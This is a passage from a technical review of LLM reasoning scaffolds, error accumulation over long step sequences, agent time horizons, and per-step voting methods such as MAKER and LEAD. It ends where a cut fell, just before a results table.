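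Most of the sorting gain therefore probably comes from a good algorithm and an exact evaluator. The gain is useful evidence that splitting a task well helps, but weak evidence that a graph makes a model reason better. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) makes a similar general point that when the user specifies the structure, nobody can attribute the gains to measured properties of the task.

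By contrast, *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) found that graph-structured reasoning was more accurate than chains or trees, especially on hard mathematics problems. But accuracy also rose with the number of tokens and the running time, so the extra computation may explain part of the difference.

Merging makes more sense for tasks that code can't do, such as combining several overlapping confidentiality agreements into one document. Besta and colleagues report that the graph did better on this task too. The model scored each draft from 0 to 10 for how much information it retained and how little it repeated, so the result depends on the model's judgment.

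Newer models also need less help with sorting. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tested seven models on sorting lists of up to 256 items in a single call. On ordinary numbers and words, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.984 out of 1 and GPT-4o scored 0.931. Both models almost always got the order right, and most of their errors were items dropped from or added to long lists, much like GPT-3.5's lost digits. These lists contained no repeats, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

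### Choosing the plan automatically

If the results depend heavily on the user's plan, an obvious next step is to have a program find the plan. Riesen and von Niederhäusern (2026), in *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, trained a small neural network to do this. At each step, it adds an operation to the plan, removes the last layer or stops. Across five tasks, including sorting and adding up lists, it solved about 94% of the problem sizes used in training and 75% of all sizes tested.

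A person still had to supply the operations, including a special way to split sets. Training and testing also used a simulation that replaced GPT-3.5 with a random draw, so each attempt succeeded or failed independently. In Besta and colleagues' run, four of five attempts made the same mistake, so retrying may work less well with a real model than in the simulation.

Gimenes, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ARIES*, used a language model to choose the operations. It reads a description of the current graph and decides whether to split, solve, refine, merge or discard thoughts. Five calls vote on each decision, and another call carries it out. For comparison, they tuned three fixed graphs for each task. The table shows the average sorting error with Llama 3.1 405B in both roles:

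| Digits to sort | One direct call | Tuned fixed graphs | Graph chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 5.07 | 2.22–3.46 | 9.15 |
| 128 | 12.75 | 12.65–18.65 | 32.74 |

The model's choices worked well for short lists but badly for long ones, which need more merges. Even at 32 digits, a merge succeeded only about 60% of the time. Fixed graphs still helped at 64 digits, but at 128 digits the best of them did no better than a single call, although tuning it had taken 4,888 calls. With the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, the fixed graphs did better than the model's choices even at 32 digits.

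On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the results were almost the reverse. The fixed graphs solved 60% to 68% of the problems, fewer than a single direct call (77.4%), while the model-chosen graph solved 89.0% with an average of 5.3 calls. Perhaps the fixed plans split functions that the model could have written in one step. The scaffold also runs tests on the code and uses the results to correct it, which a single call can't do, so better planning may not explain the whole gain.

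### Building the graph during the run

Other scaffolds have the model build the graph for each problem. In *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (Pandey, Ghukasyan and colleagues, 2025), the model proposes up to three thoughts at a time and links them to earlier ones. The program then opens a smaller graph inside each thought the model judges complex, and the model answers the others directly.

Pandey and colleagues found that this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, from 37.4% to 49.5% when the answer options were shuffled. In the unshuffled version, where the first option is always correct, accuracy rose only from 54.6% to 55.1%. The model's direct answers seem to have benefited from a preference for the first option, so the shuffled test is probably more informative. On the 20 hardest Game of 24 puzzles, the graph solved 10, compared with 4 for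 a chain of thought.

On 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, the results depend on the scoring. Accuracy rose from 72% to 80% when GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference, but fell from 54% to 51% when the wording had to match exactly. Pandey and colleagues compared the graph with single calls and an iterative method, but not with a vote at the same budget.

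Huang (2026), in *Reasoning Topology Matters*, had the model build a graph of facts, subgoals, constraints and conclusions, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A controller then picks the unresolved node with the highest score:

score = w_u · uncertainty + w_d · dependency + w_c · conflict

Uncertainty is 1 minus the confidence. Dependency is the share of unresolved later nodes that this one would unblock, and conflict is 1 if the node contradicts another. The default weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

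Suppose node A has an uncertainty of 0.7 and a dependency of 0.5, while node B has 0.55 and 1.0, and neither has a conflict. A scores 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.48 and B scores 0.22 + 0.40 = 0.62, so the model works on B next. If it considered only uncertainty, it would work on A. The model's confidence estimates are rough. It tended to report near-perfect confidence at the start, so the program had to cap the value below 0.5 to keep the process from ending immediately.

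Huang tested chains, trees and graphs on four tasks and scored all methods with the same automatic matching. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, in that order. ProofWriter is a collection of logic problems.

| Task | Chain | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.5, 91.0, 82.0 | 69.5, 76.5, 63.5 | 82.0, 91.5, 91.5 |
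| Game of 24 | 58.0, 48.0, 48.0 | 11.0, 59.0, 38.0 | 75.0, 61.0, 38.0 |
| HotpotQA | 86.3, 68.0, 72.3 | 72.3, 73.0, 73.7 | 73.3, 73.3, 77.3 |
| ProofWriter | 43.3, 79.7, 76.3 | 51.7, 61.7, 70.7 | 49.0, 57.7, 65.0 |

The chain made one call per problem and often did as well as the graph or better. On GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, the graph used about 16 times as many tokens as the chain and solved fewer problems. The graph did well on the Game of 24 with two of the models, but the tree was a weak baseline there. The tree proposed only three candidates at a time and solved 11% of the problems with GPT-4o-mini, far below the 74% that Yao and colleagues got with GPT-4 in 2023.

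Exact matching may underrate the graph on HotpotQA because its answers were wordier. Huang's main comparison therefore used a model to judge the graph's answers, which raised its score with GPT-4o-mini to 91.0%, but kept exact matching for the other two methods. When the same judge was used for all three, the chain scored 95.7%, the graph 91.0% and the tree 88.0%.

Huang also had the model propose the controller's weights in a single call before the test. The proposed weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 raised GPT-4o-mini's score on ProofWriter from 51.3% to 54.0%. The gain may be chance, because the default weights scored 49.7% in another run. With Llama, picking the next node at random scored 63.3%, compared with 52.7% for the default weights and 53.7% for the model's own. A plain chain of thought scored 79.7%.

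## How errors build up over a long run of steps

A good plan doesn't help if the model carries out its steps wrongly, as GPT-3.5 did when it merged the sorted lists. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separate planning, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. The model also needs to know how to do each kind of step. A wrong answer can come from a failure in any of the three, so a test of execution has to supply the plan and the knowledge.

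### The simplest error model

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. To find the number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides:

n · ln p = ln s, so n = ln s / ln p

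| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models generate one token at a time). Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. When errors are rare, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it extends the run from 69 steps to 138.

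The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and in their experiments accuracy did not stay constant.

### A task with the plan supplied

Each model received a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 35 and "chair" is −12, the words "apple, chair, apple" should produce the totals 35, 23 and 58. Since the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), it only has to execute the plan.

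The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to reply with only the total. All but the two smallest got the first total right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, that would mean an accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task doesn't require them to know more than the smaller ones.

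Models seem to struggle most with keeping a running total while doing something else. They were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so the error rate wasn't constant.

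### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake couldn't lower the score just by carrying over.

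Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But when more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell in all of these models, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct worked examples.

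Reasoning training removed the effect, but ordinary chain-of-thought prompting didn't. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards the right answer instead of the likely continuation, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh.

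They also tried two remedies that don't require training. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped considerably, because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. A scaffold can do the same by building a fresh prompt for every call, whereas adding to a single transcript exposes the model to all its earlier mistakes. The other remedy was to prompt the model to recheck its previous total. This helped Gemma models at first, but the extra text used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

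In another test, the model received many words at once and had to return only their sum. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than about six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, these lengths correspond to one uncorrected mistake in about 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 540 for Gemini. All four models date from 2025 and are well behind the current ones.

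Self-conditioning may also affect agents on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and judged that about 48% of failures in the simulated household ALFWorld followed a similar pattern, as did 33% in an online shopping test and 20% in a test of general assistants. These are rough estimates, because a reader has to decide whether an earlier mistake caused a later one.

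### Knowing a procedure and following it

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move. They did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero.

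A collapse like this can happen even if the model still understands the puzzle. At 99% accuracy per move, the simple formula gives a success rate of 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and less than 0.01% for ten.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution procedure into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. In both the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, the collapse still came at about the same size as before. Goedecke noted in a blog post about the study that the procedure did let some models solve a puzzle with one more disk. Each extra disk about doubles the number of moves, so under the simple formula, solving a puzzle with one more disk would mean making about half as many errors per move.

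Some failures don't fit a constant error rate. With ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi, Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with twelve it went wrong before move 50. In a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, it got no further than move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few large river-crossing puzzles in training. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed with greedy decoding and did slightly better with sampling, so random sampling wasn't the main cause.

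Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the study had tested whether models could write out long lists, not whether they could reason. When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models were right nearly every time, though in only a few trials. Lawsen also pointed out that models sometimes cut a list short on purpose, and that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people had no solution.

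Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles, but replied that models had already failed with three pairs. They added that models made mistakes long before reaching any limit on length, typically within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves for ten disks. They also argued that programs for solving the puzzles were probably in the training data, so a model's ability to write one is little evidence of reasoning.

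Both results can be right because the experiments measure different things. The programs show that the models knew the procedure, even if only from memory, and the move lists show that they couldn't follow it reliably for hundreds of moves. Sinha and colleagues interpret the puzzle study in much the same way, arguing that the models began with the correct plan but then made mistakes carrying it out.

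Showing the model the result of each move may not be enough to prevent this. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models played such puzzles move by move in a simulated environment. They still failed on the larger puzzles and often returned to positions they had already visited.

### Arithmetic with every step written out

A larger Tower of Hanoi has more moves and also more disks to keep track of. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, wanted to vary the number of steps separately, so they used plain arithmetic. Each prompt contains two numbers and a complete list of instructions. Here is one of their short procedures, worked through for the inputs 6 and 2:

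| Instruction | Value |
|---|---|
| S₃ = S₁ + S₂ | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| S₄ = S₃ − S₂ | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| S₅ = S₄ ÷ S₂ | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 |
| S₆ = S₅ × S₃ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| S₇ = S₆ − S₄ | 24 − 6 = 18 |

The benchmark has 55,000 examples with 5 to 95 steps. Panda and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights, of 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. For the ten models that usually showed their work, the researchers also checked each step against the model's own earlier values. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%.

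A constant error rate would produce almost the same drop in the second measure, even though these numbers seem to show that models get worse at each step as procedures get longer. If each step is correct with probability p, the expected number of correct steps before the first error in a procedure of n steps is p + p² + … + pⁿ. With an accuracy of 96.1% per step, that is 4.4 of 5 steps (89%) and 24 of 95 steps (25%). In the long procedures, the models completed about 27 steps before the first error, more than in the short ones.

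Accuracy on the final answer fell more slowly than a constant error rate would predict. If every step had the same independent chance of error, 63% accuracy at 5 steps would imply about 0.02% at 95 steps, but actual accuracy was 20%. The averages cover models of different strength and operations of different difficulty, and long procedures are mostly solved by the best models on the easiest operations, which keeps the average up. Accuracy on addition and subtraction, for example, was about 35 points higher than on multiplication and division. Models can also reach the correct answer despite a wrong step, which happened in 12% to 20% of all examples for seven of the ten models.

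Arithmetic slips were the most common first error at every length, but the share of first errors that involved using the wrong value or skipping a step rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as runs got longer. Accuracy fell by about 24 points when instructions could refer to values from up to seven steps back rather than only from the previous step. Both results suggest that models lose track of intermediate values.

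Some failures had little to do with calculation. At 95 steps, 43% of the wrong responses contained no readable answer, up from 29% at 5 steps. One model, Magistral, mostly made small rounding errors. Raising the error tolerance from 0.1% to 1% increased its share of steps before the first error from 52% to 85%.

Panda and colleagues say that they measure a known failure without proposing a mechanism for it. They also didn't test any commercial frontier models.

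### Rival explanations

Several mechanisms could explain why long runs fail. They imply different results at a late step if someone first corrects all the earlier answers.

| Explanation | What changes during the run | After correcting the earlier answers | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | Nothing, since the error rate is constant | No change | More accurate steps, or a vote on each step |
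| Self-conditioning | Errors rise with the number of visible mistakes | Errors fall back | Hiding or correcting mistakes |
| Diluted attention | Errors rise with the number of steps | Errors stay high | Shorter chains |
| Instability limit | The model's lead for the right conclusion shrinks | Unclear, unless the correction acts as a reset | Breaking the run into segments |

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue for diluted attention. As a chain of reasoning grows, the model has to spread its attention over more text, so it retrieves the current state less precisely. They assume that the error rate at step d rises in a straight line, ε₀ + cd, where ε₀ is the rate at the start and c is the increase per step. The chance of no error in d steps is then at most about

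exp(−ε₀d − cd²/2)

GPT-4o's estimated error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. Its chance of success therefore falls to 50% after about 22 steps, compared with 34 if the error rate stayed at 2%. Across twelve models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell to 50% after 19 to 31 steps. A rising error rate also fitted GPT-4o's results on 5,000 puzzles significantly better than a constant one.

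The evidence that attention is the cause is weaker. In five models with public weights, attention was more spread out when accuracy was lower, but both also change with chain length. Guo and colleagues estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. Their main puzzle also doesn't isolate execution, because the model has to find a series of swaps that puts a list into a given order. Access to an exact solver raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%, but the solver did the planning as well as the execution.

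Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, makes a more general claim. Liao defines a model's decision advantage as the probability it assigns to the right conclusion minus the probability it assigns to the opposite. If noise multiplies this advantage by at most η at every step, with η below 1, an initial advantage ρ₀ shrinks to at most ρ₀ηᴸ after L steps. It falls below a threshold τ at the latest when

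L* = ln(ρ₀/τ) / (−ln η)

With η = 0.99, an initial advantage of 0.9 falls to 0.1 within about 219 steps. Liao concludes that long reasoning has to be split into shorter segments, with the model consolidating its results between them. This would be a reason to use graphs like those in Graph of Thoughts. However, Liao assumes that the advantage shrinks steadily and doesn't derive this from how models work. The theorem also leaves out backtracking and outside checks, which reasoning models and scaffolds use to recover from errors.

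Sinha and colleagues' experiment tests these explanations most directly, because it changes the history and keeps the length the same. It rules out purely independent slips for models without reasoning, since their accuracy depended on earlier mistakes. It also supports an effect of length in small models, even with a perfect history. But the largest models had almost no such effect over 100 turns, and GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers in one call, so any limit imposed by attention must vary greatly between tasks and models. The explanations are compatible with one another. Guo and colleagues found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely, which is close to self-conditioning.

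When a model uses the wrong value for S₄, only measurements inside the model can show whether the right value was missing from its hidden states or present but unused.

### How long agents work in late 2026

Agents now complete far longer tasks than these experiments might suggest. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert would take to do it. It defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

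GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

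The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

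A time horizon also can't be converted into a number of steps, because it describes how hard a task is, and agents often take fewer actions than people do. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its agents can also run code and see the results, so they can correct some mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, but tests expose nine in ten of these mistakes in time to undo them. The rate of uncorrected errors is then 0.1%, and the number of steps the agent can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to 693.

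This would help to explain why progress is slower on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work from the November update. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

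Failures also cluster on particular tasks, which the simple model does not account for. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result all six times.

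## Running each step in its own call and voting on the result

The reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* made mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi long before the 1,023rd move. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported a run of 1,048,575 moves, enough to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, without an error. Their scaffold, MAKER, makes a separate call for every move, repeats the call until one answer has a clear lead, and discards responses that look confused. They used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model with no reasoning training.

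### One call per move

Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move disk 1, the smallest, to the next peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is. With two disks, this puts disk 1 on the middle peg, disk 2 on the last peg and then disk 1 on top of disk 2. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and the program copies both into the next prompt.

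No call's prompt includes the rest of the run, so old mistakes can't accumulate there and lead to new ones. The error rate per move hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added disks.

The model only has to follow a strategy that a person has already written down. Cognizant, whose AI lab developed MAKER, describes this in its announcement *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as executing "a known plan" and leaves planning for later work. A few lines of code could make the same million moves almost for free, so the run tests reliability and is not a practical way to solve the puzzle.

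### Voting until one answer leads by k

The program accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. Suppose a step has two candidate answers and each response is independently right with probability p. With k = 3, the votes might come in as right, wrong, right, right, right, which ends the voting at four to one. This sequence has probability p⁴(1 − p). If every vote is swapped, the wrong answer wins four to one, with probability p(1 − p)⁴. The first sequence is therefore p³/(1 − p)³ times as likely as the second.

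The same ratio applies to every possible race, because the winner always finishes exactly k votes ahead. Adding up all the races gives

P(right) / P(wrong) = pᵏ / (1 − p)ᵏ

One of the two answers eventually wins, so the probabilities sum to 1 and

P(right) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

| Accuracy of one response | Accuracy with a lead of 3 | Accuracy with a lead of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9986 | 0.999998 |
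| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Voting makes a step more reliable if the model usually gets it right, and less reliable if the model usually gets it wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same turning point at one half for a vote with a fixed number of samples, and identifies it as Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this theorem, a jury becomes more reliable as it grows if each juror is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is wrong more than half the time.

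With more than two candidates, the right answer can win without a majority, but it has to be the model's most likely answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the right answer will almost certainly get more votes than any less likely wrong answer and fewer than any more likely one.

If all n steps are equally accurate, the chance of finishing a run without mistakes is P(right)ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per response, a run of 1,048,575 moves has practically no chance of this without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes raises the chance to 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a million-step run needs few votes per step.

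The number of votes needed also depends on p. Voting until one answer leads by three takes 3.7 votes on average at p = 0.9 and about 8 at p = 0.6.

Voting becomes much more expensive if each call makes several moves, because two responses agree only if all their moves match. Under Meyerson and colleagues' model, with 99% accuracy per move, each move would be about 2.7 times as expensive with 100 moves per call and about 23,000 times as expensive with 1,000.

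### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated p for several models on a random sample of steps. This is easy in the Tower of Hanoi, where the strategy determines the right move at every position, but they acknowledge that it may be harder for other problems. Small models without reasoning training had error rates similar to those of more advanced reasoning models. The open model gpt-oss-20b had the lowest projected cost, but the team chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable over millions of calls.

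They set k to 3, the smallest lead that gave at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. By the formula, if one response in a thousand is wrong, raising the lead from two votes to three increases the chance of a perfect run from 35% to 99.9%.

Three votes for each move require more than 3.1 million responses. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars over the other commercial models. A reasoning model with a higher price per token would have cost more even if it had never made a mistake. Most of the cost came from the first three rounds of sampling, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after that.

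They also tried a version in which the model has to find the subtasks itself. It splits a multiplication into two simpler problems, votes on the proposed splits, solves the parts and votes again on how to combine them. With gpt-4.1-mini and enough votes, this version solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The result is preliminary. A calculator can do the same task, but the task tests whether the model can plan the steps itself.

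### Errors that repeat

The voting formula assumes that responses to the same step fail independently and that no step is much harder than the others. In an encouraging early check, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step went wrong both times.

Some steps in the full run were harder than others. At an error rate of about one in a thousand responses, only one or two of the million steps should have had a wrong answer in both of the first two votes. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting.

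MAKER reduces these repeated errors by discarding any response that shows one of two warning signs, or red flags, and drawing another instead of repairing it. The first red flag is excessive length. Accuracy dropped to around 90% once a response passed about 700 tokens, so the main run capped responses at 750. In one very long response, the model tried to move disk 2 out from under disk 1, found three legal moves when there should have been only one under the strategy, and repeated its reasoning until it reached the token limit. The second red flag is a formatting error. Discarding these responses had little effect on the average error rate but clearly reduced the number of steps with two wrong votes.

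The format check also relies on some knowledge of the puzzle, since it rejects any position that doesn't include each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once. It detects a lost disk but not an illegal move.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, so the top disk comes last. In two wrong responses, the model correctly read disk 1 as the top of the first peg, but on the third peg it mistook disk 14, the first in the list, for the top disk. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, which the rules forbid because disk 2 was on top. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples.

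The responses show the misreading quite clearly, but not why the model read one list from the correct end and another from the wrong end, or why this position led to so many more errors than a million similar ones. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason for the high error rates at a few steps, and suggest rewording the prompt to avoid them. They also note that a single abnormally hard step can ruin a long run.

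### A puzzle with a few very hard steps

In 2026, another group tested one-call-per-move execution on a less forgiving puzzle and developed a method called LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition). In Checkers Jumping, n red checkers start on the left of a row, n blue ones on the right, and one cell between them is empty. Red moves only right and blue only left. A checker can slide into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other colour, and the goal is to swap the two groups. With one checker on each side, the solution takes three moves:

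R _ B → _ R B → B R _ → B _ R

With n on each side, it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. The prompt describes how to find a good move by avoiding three losing patterns, so the model again only has to follow instructions.

The researchers compared three ways of solving a puzzle. A single call can write out all the moves. With restarts, a call writes as many moves as it can, and a new call continues from the position it reached. The program can also make one call per move, as MAKER does. Splitting the run into several calls generally made it more stable. GPT-5.2 was an exception and did better with restarts than with one call per move, perhaps because a longer call keeps some of the recent moves in context.

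They also measured the error rate of each step by giving OpenAI's o4-mini the correct position and sampling the step many times. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, no step had an error rate above 0.08. Even if all 4,095 moves for 12 disks had that error rate, voting on each move until one answer led by five votes would produce a perfect run about 98% of the time.

In Checkers Jumping, most steps were easy, but a few had error rates above 0.5, which can't be seen from the average. Suppose that 194 of the 195 steps for n = 13 are always right and the other is right 40% of the time. The average accuracy is 99.7%, and if every step had that accuracy, voting with a lead of three would almost guarantee a perfect run. But the actual chance of a perfect run would be 23%, and a larger lead would lower it.

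Most errors in this puzzle came from writing the new board, not from choosing the move. At two of o4-mini's hardest steps, the usual mistake was to leave one red checker out of a long row of them, which made the board one cell too short. At step 150, o4-mini chose the right move in all 50 attempts but wrote two different boards, one 33 times and the other 17 times. When the model only had to write the new board, it was about as accurate as when it did the whole step. In the Tower of Hanoi, most errors were in choosing the move.

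Ordinary code can update a board without error, so a practical scaffold wouldn't leave that to the model. If it did, the program could still count the checkers and discard any board of the wrong length, just as MAKER checks for missing disks. The puzzle is still a useful test because many real tasks have no such count to check.

An error of this kind is also permanent, because the next call receives only the short board, not the longer one before it, and the model treats that board as correct. The researchers call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Making one call per move protects the model from its earlier mistakes, but also removes the information it would need to notice and undo one. The greedy agents that Wang, Wu and colleagues tested also rarely recovered from an early error.

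### Hard for one model, easy for another

The LEAD researchers then checked whether different models had trouble with the same steps. For each model, they counted the errors at every step of the 13-checker puzzle over 50 trials and divided by the total, which gives the share of that model's errors at each step. For two models with shares Pᵢ and Qᵢ at step i, the total variation distance is

½ · Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

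It is 0 if the two models' errors are spread over the steps in the same way and 1 if they never err at the same step. Every pair of models was further apart than separate sets of runs by the same model, so chance alone doesn't explain the differences. (They had only one set of runs for DeepSeek's model, so they couldn't compare it with itself.)

Two of o4-mini's hardest steps, 150 and 168, came late in the run, while two of GPT-5.2's, 16 and 17, came near the start. GPT-5.2 also made a different mistake, adding an extra blue checker to a long row of blue ones.

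A reasonable guess from the text is that both models lose count in rows of identical letters. But this doesn't explain why o4-mini loses a checker at step 150 and writes many similar rows correctly, or why one model tends to drop a checker and the other to add one. Repeated sampling can show where and how often a model fails, but not why the step is hard for that model and easy for another.

### Looking several moves ahead

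LEAD tries to get past hard steps by reaching them from different starting points. It works as follows:

1. From the current position, the program prompts the model for the next eight moves and boards instead of one, and repeats this to collect several continuations.
2. The first move and board in each continuation count as a vote for the current step.
3. Continuations that began a few steps earlier also contain a prediction for the current step, and these count as votes too.
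4. When one answer leads by three votes, the program accepts it, moves one step forward and repeats the process.

The window for these predictions covered three steps for o4-mini and four for GPT-5.2. If eight new continuations split evenly between two boards, a method that uses one call per move has no other votes to break the tie and must choose at random. If 16 predictions from the two previous positions favour the right board by 14 to 2, LEAD selects it by 18 votes to 6.

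This helps only if earlier starting points are more reliable, and for GPT-5.2 they were. When GPT-5.2 started at step 63, the hardest step in the 15-checker puzzle, it got that step right half the time. When it started one move earlier and reached the same step as its second prediction, it was right 74% of the time. When it started two or three moves earlier, it was always right.

The move and the correct board were the same in every case, and only the text before them differed. The difficulty therefore depends on the starting position in the prompt and on whatever the model computes from it, as well as on the move.

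Predicting eight moves is harder than predicting one, and o4-mini became less accurate the further ahead it predicted. Its average accuracy per step fell slightly, but its accuracy on the hardest steps rose. GPT-5.2's accuracy was more stable. If its first prediction was right, the next ones usually were too.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. Both voting methods required a lead of three.

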